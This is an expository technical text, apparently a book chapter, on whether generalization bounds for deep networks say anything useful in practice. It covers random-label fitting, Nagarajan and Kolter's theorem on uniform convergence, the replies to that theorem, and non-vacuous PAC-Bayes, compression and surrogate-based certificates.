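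Expected shortfall at level q, which banks use to measure market risk, is the mean of the outcomes below the q-quantile. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* first estimates the quantile with a network f, then fits a second network to the values min(Y − f(X), 0) + q·f(X), whose conditional mean is q times the expected shortfall if f is exact. A small error in f changes this mean only to second order, because the derivative with respect to f is q − Pr(Y < f | X), which is zero at the true quantile. The second regression keeps only the lower tail of Y, so its noise is skewed even when Y is symmetric. The paper therefore fits the second network with a Huber loss whose threshold grows with n. Under heavy tails the Huber estimator converges faster than least squares and has exponentially small failure probabilities, and under light tails it loses almost no accuracy.

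## Checking whether a bound says anything at the actual sample size

A bound with the best possible rate can still be useless for a particular trained network, either because the network violates an assumption or because the bound's value is vacuous. It makes sense to check the assumptions first, because if they fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, even when the computed value is small.

### Whether the theorem covers the trained network

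A uniform bound covers a trained network only if the network lies in a class chosen before seeing the sample. In the running example every weight is at most 1 in absolute value, but plain gradient descent does not enforce this limit. Suppose training ends with a largest weight of 3. As with weight norms, we can use a bound that holds simultaneously for the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Using the limit 4 adds 3 log 4 nats for each of the 231 weights, about 960 in total, and raises the fast bound at n = 1,000,000 from 0.089 to 0.11. Projected gradient descent avoids the problem by moving any weight outside the allowed range back to the edge after every step.

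The bound also has to account for the choice of architecture. If a designer tried 20 architectures on the same sample, adding log 20, about 3 nats, to the entropy of the largest covers all of them. But nobody can list the architectures that researchers would have tried on a popular benchmark if earlier results on it had been different.

A bound on the gap between training and test error holds for every network in the class, no matter how it was trained. An excess-risk bound also includes the optimisation error, which is zero for a classifier that makes no training errors but unknown in noisy regression.

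Some recent analyses avoid the unknown minimiser. Jiao and colleagues describe one that compares the output of projected gradient descent with an explicit network built to approximate the target. The architecture runs many small networks in parallel. Projected gradient descent provably converges for this architecture, so a single argument covers approximation, sampling and training. The result depends on the architecture and the training constraints, and Jiao and colleagues list removing that dependence as an open problem.

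In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) separate the directions in which training reduced the loss from those in which it did not, and prove that error remaining in the second group has no effect on any test prediction. For squared loss, a linear map converts the change in the training outputs exactly into the change in the test outputs. The theorem holds even when the network's tangent kernel, which records how a training step on one input changes the output at another, changes greatly during training. In their experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the predicted test changes still had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones. The map depends on the whole training path and on the test inputs, so the theorem explains a single run and does not give a number computable from n and the architecture.

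### The trivial value

Suppose now that the class of the running example contains the target and that training finds the exact minimiser. The centres of a sup-norm cover do not depend on the data, so the finite-class argument applies to them directly, without random signs. With Hoeffding's exponential moment, the slow bound on the expected excess risk is 9√(H(ε)/(2n)) + 12ε. The fast bound is 18ε + 22(H(ε) + 1)/n. At the best radius for each, the values are:

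| n | slow bound | fast bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.089 |

At n = 10,000, the slow bound is just below the trivial value of 4 but far above the stricter threshold of 1. The smaller of the two bounds falls below 1 at about 76,000 points, or 330 per parameter. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in estimating the risk of one trained network by 0.122 with 10,000 fresh points.

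The next example is a network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on n = 50,000 images in ten classes until it makes no training errors. There are N = 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so the slow bound on the error rate is √(log N/(2n)) = 14.9. This bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The fast rate does not help. A network whose true error exceeds p classifies all n images correctly with probability at most (1 − p)^n, so the probability that any such network on the list does this is at most N(1 − p)^n. Guessing has an error of 0.9, and for p = 0.9 this product is N/10^50,000, where 10^50,000 is the number of ways to label the images. The bound is therefore better than guessing only if N is smaller than 10^50,000, which means that describing a network takes fewer bits than listing the training labels. The labels take 166,000 bits, or 0.17 per parameter, and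 the network stored at 32 bits per parameter takes 193 times as many.

### Networks that fit random labels

A more careful count of the same class would not lower these numbers much. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks with the same settings on a copy with every label randomized. The table shows their results without weight decay or data augmentation.

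| network | parameters | test accuracy, true labels | training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of Gaussian noise, and a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

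A bound that depends only on the architecture and n has the same value whether the network is trained on true or random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9 for true labels too. The class fits random labels almost perfectly, so its Rademacher complexity is close to 1. Uniform stability, which measures how much the learned network changes when one data point changes, fails too, because its definition does not depend on the labels.

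Explicit regularisation does not change these results much. Without weight decay and random cropping, the small Inception network's test accuracy falls from 89.05% to 85.75%, still far above guessing. With weight decay, most of the networks could still fit random labels, though AlexNet could not.

The conclusion still stands a decade later. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the class is not simple even if one counts only the functions that training actually reaches. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure with the true labels by adding a penalty that pushes apart the internal representations of images from the same class. Six-layer networks trained on SVHN, a set of house-number images, still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell towards chance for all four activation functions. So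 neither the architecture nor a perfect fit to correct labels determines the test error.

### Whether the bound falls as the sample grows

Norm-based bounds can distinguish a network that fits true labels from one that fits random labels, because the two may have different weights. But the numerators of these bounds depend on the measured weights, which change with the sample size n.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the test error and two published bounds, one of them the spectrally normalised margin bound, change with the sample size n. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1. At every sample size, they stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least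 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, both bounds grew at least like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data makes the test error 2.7 times smaller but the bounds at least 4.8 times larger.

Parameter-counting bounds fall like 1/√n but are far too large at the sample sizes in question. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) tested whether the growth arises because the margins are unusual only near the training points, and found no strong evidence that it does.

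Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, find that the learning rate or the variant of stochastic gradient descent can determine whether the path norm grows or shrinks with n, although the network's accuracy hardly changes. A trend measured under one training recipe therefore does not show how the bound behaves under another.

### Whether the bound ranks networks correctly

A bound that is much too large could still be useful for choosing between networks, if a larger bound went with a larger gap between training and test error. Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing more than 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different hyperparameters. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) cites this work for the finding that norm-based measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation, so using such a measure to choose a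 network can be worse than choosing at random.

Zhang and Louis also look at PAC-Bayes measures, which compare a distribution over trained weights with a distribution fixed in advance. One such measure, whose fixed distribution is centred at the origin, is less sensitive to training settings than most, but it does not reflect differences between easy and hard data sets at all. A different PAC-Bayes bound, which works with functions instead of weights, captures these differences, but it is not computed from the trained network.

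Rescaling a hidden ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged but can change a weight-based measure arbitrarily, which explains part of the instability. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove this freedom by searching for the rescaling that gives the smallest PAC-Bayes bound. In fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the search typically cut the complexity term to a quarter of its size, which halved the bound because the bound contains the square root of that term. Some vacuous bounds became informative.

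### What Nagarajan and Kolter proved

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a theorem about uniform convergence itself. It concerns a linear classifier, and each input has two parts. The first, x₁, equals 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so x₁ alone determines the label. The second, x₂, has D coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance 32/D each, unrelated to the label. The weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step of size 1. This gives the weights

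w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ_i y_i x₂,i.

On a new input, the label times the output is 4 plus a noise term with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). For D = 1,000n the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly one input in 25,000. On a training input, the label times the output is about 36, because the noise part of that input is one of the terms in w₂ and adds about 32.

If we reverse the sign of the noise part of every training input and keep the labels, the new sample is exactly as likely as the old one because the noise is symmetric. But the 32 is now subtracted, so the total is about −28 and the classifier gets all n points wrong.

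The theorem covers even the most favourable version of uniform convergence. An analyst may discard any set of samples with total probability δ ≤ ¼ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the remaining samples. The gap is then the largest |P f − P_n f| over these samples and classifiers, where f is the classifier's error. For any ε > 0, if D is at least a constant times n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε), the gap is at least 1 − ε, although the true generalisation error is at most ε. This is because a random sample and its reversed version both remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ ≥ ½, so at least one such pair remains. The classifier learned from one sample in the pair has an error of 1 on the other.

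In this pair the sample error of 1 exceeds the true error, which is close to 0, so the theorem is about the two-sided supremum. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that it would not apply to a one-sided bound, which would limit only how far the true error exceeds the sample error. They add that existing proofs bound the two-sided version, and that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples. They say their results do not exclude uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

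The second example is a ReLU network, and the evidence for it is experimental. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained on 4,000 to 65,000 points, learns to separate the classes, and its test error falls roughly like 1/√n. Moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives a sample with the same distribution, but the network misclassifies every point in it.

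Later papers often state the result more broadly. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that it makes every uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. The theorem covers only particular distributions and algorithms. Its sets contain no such networks, and it holds even if every classifier in the set has a test error of at most ε.

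### Replies to the theorem

**Bounds for a surrogate.** Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, q, that is close to the learned one, ĝ. The expected gap between risk and empirical risk splits into three parts:

E(P − P_n)ℓ_ĝ = E P(ℓ_ĝ − ℓ_q) + E(P − P_n)ℓ_q + E P_n(ℓ_q − ℓ_ĝ).

Only the middle part needs a uniform bound, and q can come from a class that has one. In linear regression with more features than data points, ĝ is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits all the data exactly. Negrea and colleagues take q to be the interpolator that the same method would find if the labels had no noise. The last part then equals the average squared noise, and the first part measures how much fitting the noise harms new predictions. The first part requires a separate argument, so uniform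 convergence explains only some of the result.

**Bounds for interpolators only.** *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies regression with a few useful features and very many junk features with tiny variance. The smallest-norm interpolator fits the label noise through the junk features, which contribute almost nothing on new inputs, so its risk approaches the noise variance σ². But reversing the signs of the junk features in the sample, as in the theorem above, raises its sample loss to 4σ², so the two-sided gap is at least 3σ². Over all predictors whose norm is at most the interpolator's, the two-sided supremum tends to infinity.

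The construction of Nagarajan and Kolter cannot rule out one-sided bounds, because if an algorithm works, the set of its successful outputs trivially has a small one-sided supremum. It is hard to find such a bound without first knowing that the algorithm works. Zhou and colleagues do so for this problem by restricting the supremum to predictors that have both a low norm and zero training error, since neither property is sufficient on its own.

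Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to linear regression with general Gaussian inputs. Let T be the expected squared length of an input. With high probability, every weight vector with norm at most B and zero training error has risk at most

(1 + γ)B²T/n,

where γ tends to zero as n grows. If the inputs vary in far more than n directions, the smallest-norm interpolator has norm of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Inserting this for B gives a risk of about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))². For σ = ‖w*‖ = 1 and T/n = 0.01, that is 1.21, and no predictor can have a risk below 1. The leading constant of 1 is essential. With a constant of 2, the bound would be at least 2σ² at any sample size. Koehler and colleagues' proof relies on Gaussian inputs, and there is no comparable result for deep networks trained on images.

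Some norm-based bounds give no usable rate even when the supremum is restricted. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies bounds of the form G/κ^p, where κ is the normalised margin, on a high-dimensional linear problem. Such a bound stays above a positive constant with probability close to ½, even for a classifier whose margin is almost the largest possible.

**Sets that depend on the sample.** Training on one sample visits only a small part of the parameter space. The survey by Leroux and colleagues covers bounds that take the supremum over this part alone. The set depends on the data, so it fails the first check, and the bounds pay for this with an extra term. In a PAC-Bayes version by Dupuis and colleagues, someone fixes a distribution over possible sets in advance. For losses in [0, 1], the cost is then

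K/λ + 9λ/(8n),

in addition to twice the Rademacher complexity of the visited set. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the sets that training produces and the fixed one, plus log(1/δ), and λ > 0 is a number chosen in advance. At the best λ and n = 50,000, the cost is 0.3 for K = 1,000 and reaches 0.9 at K = 9,000. For practical optimisers, however, this information term is intractable. Work from 2026 replaces it with an assumption that changing a few data points changes the visited set only slightly.

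### Methods with informative values

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds gave the first informative values for networks with more parameters than data points.

A PAC-Bayes bound uses two distributions over a network's weights, one fixed before training and one produced by training. It limits the average true error of networks drawn from the second distribution. That error exceeds their average training error by at most about √(KL/(2n)), ignoring a logarithmic term, where KL is the divergence of the second distribution from the first. At n = 50,000, a divergence of 5,000 nats adds 0.22, and the number of parameters does not appear directly in the bound. But the bound applies to a network with random noise in its weights.

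A compression bound uses the counting argument above. It is informative if the network still performs well after pruning and rounding have reduced its description to fewer bits than it takes to encode the labels, but only for the compressed network.

Newer methods certify the original network. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the original on unlabelled inputs. The original can err only where the surrogate errs or where the two disagree, so adding the bounds on the surrogate's error and on the disagreement gives a bound on the original's error. One kind of surrogate depends on only a small part of the training set, so the remaining points act almost like a test set. Negrea and colleagues used the same idea, but they proved a bound on the difference instead of measuring it.

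Göring and colleagues train five additional networks, each without a fifth of the data. For each one they measure three things:

- the error on the held-out fifth of a k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels an image by a majority vote among the training images with the most similar representations in the network's last hidden layer;
- how often that rule disagrees with the network;
- how often the network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on unlabelled inputs.

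The sum of the three terms, plus a margin for sampling error in each, bounds the error of the network trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured terms are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%, and the margins raise the bound to 12.4%.

The table gives published values, most of them collected by Göring and colleagues.

| method | data | test error | bound | what the bound covers |
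|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) | MNIST | 2.5% | 17% | network with random weights |
| PAC-Bayes, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | 1.4% | 2.3% | network with random weights |
| compression, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | MNIST | 1% | 11.6% | compressed network |
| compression, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10 | not given | 58.2% | compressed network |
| surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | original network |
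| representation, Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | original network |
| representation, Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | original network |

The method can still give a bound too loose to be useful. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound on test error is 99.3%, while the actual test error is 37.1%. Guessing uniformly among the 100 classes would give an expected error of 99%.

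For comparison, with an ordinary test set of 10,000 labelled images and a measured error of 4.3%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 5.5% at 95% confidence, less than half the certified 12.4%. The certificates are therefore useful mainly when labelled data are too scarce to set aside. The bound of Göring and colleagues does not need the nearest-neighbour rule, because the error of each extra network on its held-out fifth is never larger than the first two quantities combined. The rule helps diagnose whether an error comes from the representation or from the final layer.

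Pretrained networks avoid the extra training. Göring and colleagues bound the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses representations from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. On ImageNet the bound is 23.1% and the measured error is 20.9%. The bound relies on the first check, because the representation must not depend on the images in the evaluation sample. The bounds also rank networks sensibly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 has a bound of 20.1% with pretrained weights and 65.8% with random weights, although both versions have the same number of parameters.

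If only a prompt is learned, the class is far smaller. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, keep a language model fixed and search for a prompt that detects hate speech. They measure a prompt's complexity as minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it. The complexity of "Is this hate speech?" is about 17 nats, compared with 22 million for the million-parameter network. With at most 160 labelled examples, their best bound is 0.468, only slightly below the 0.5 error of random guessing, and the test error is 0.112. Several of their other bounds exceed 1.
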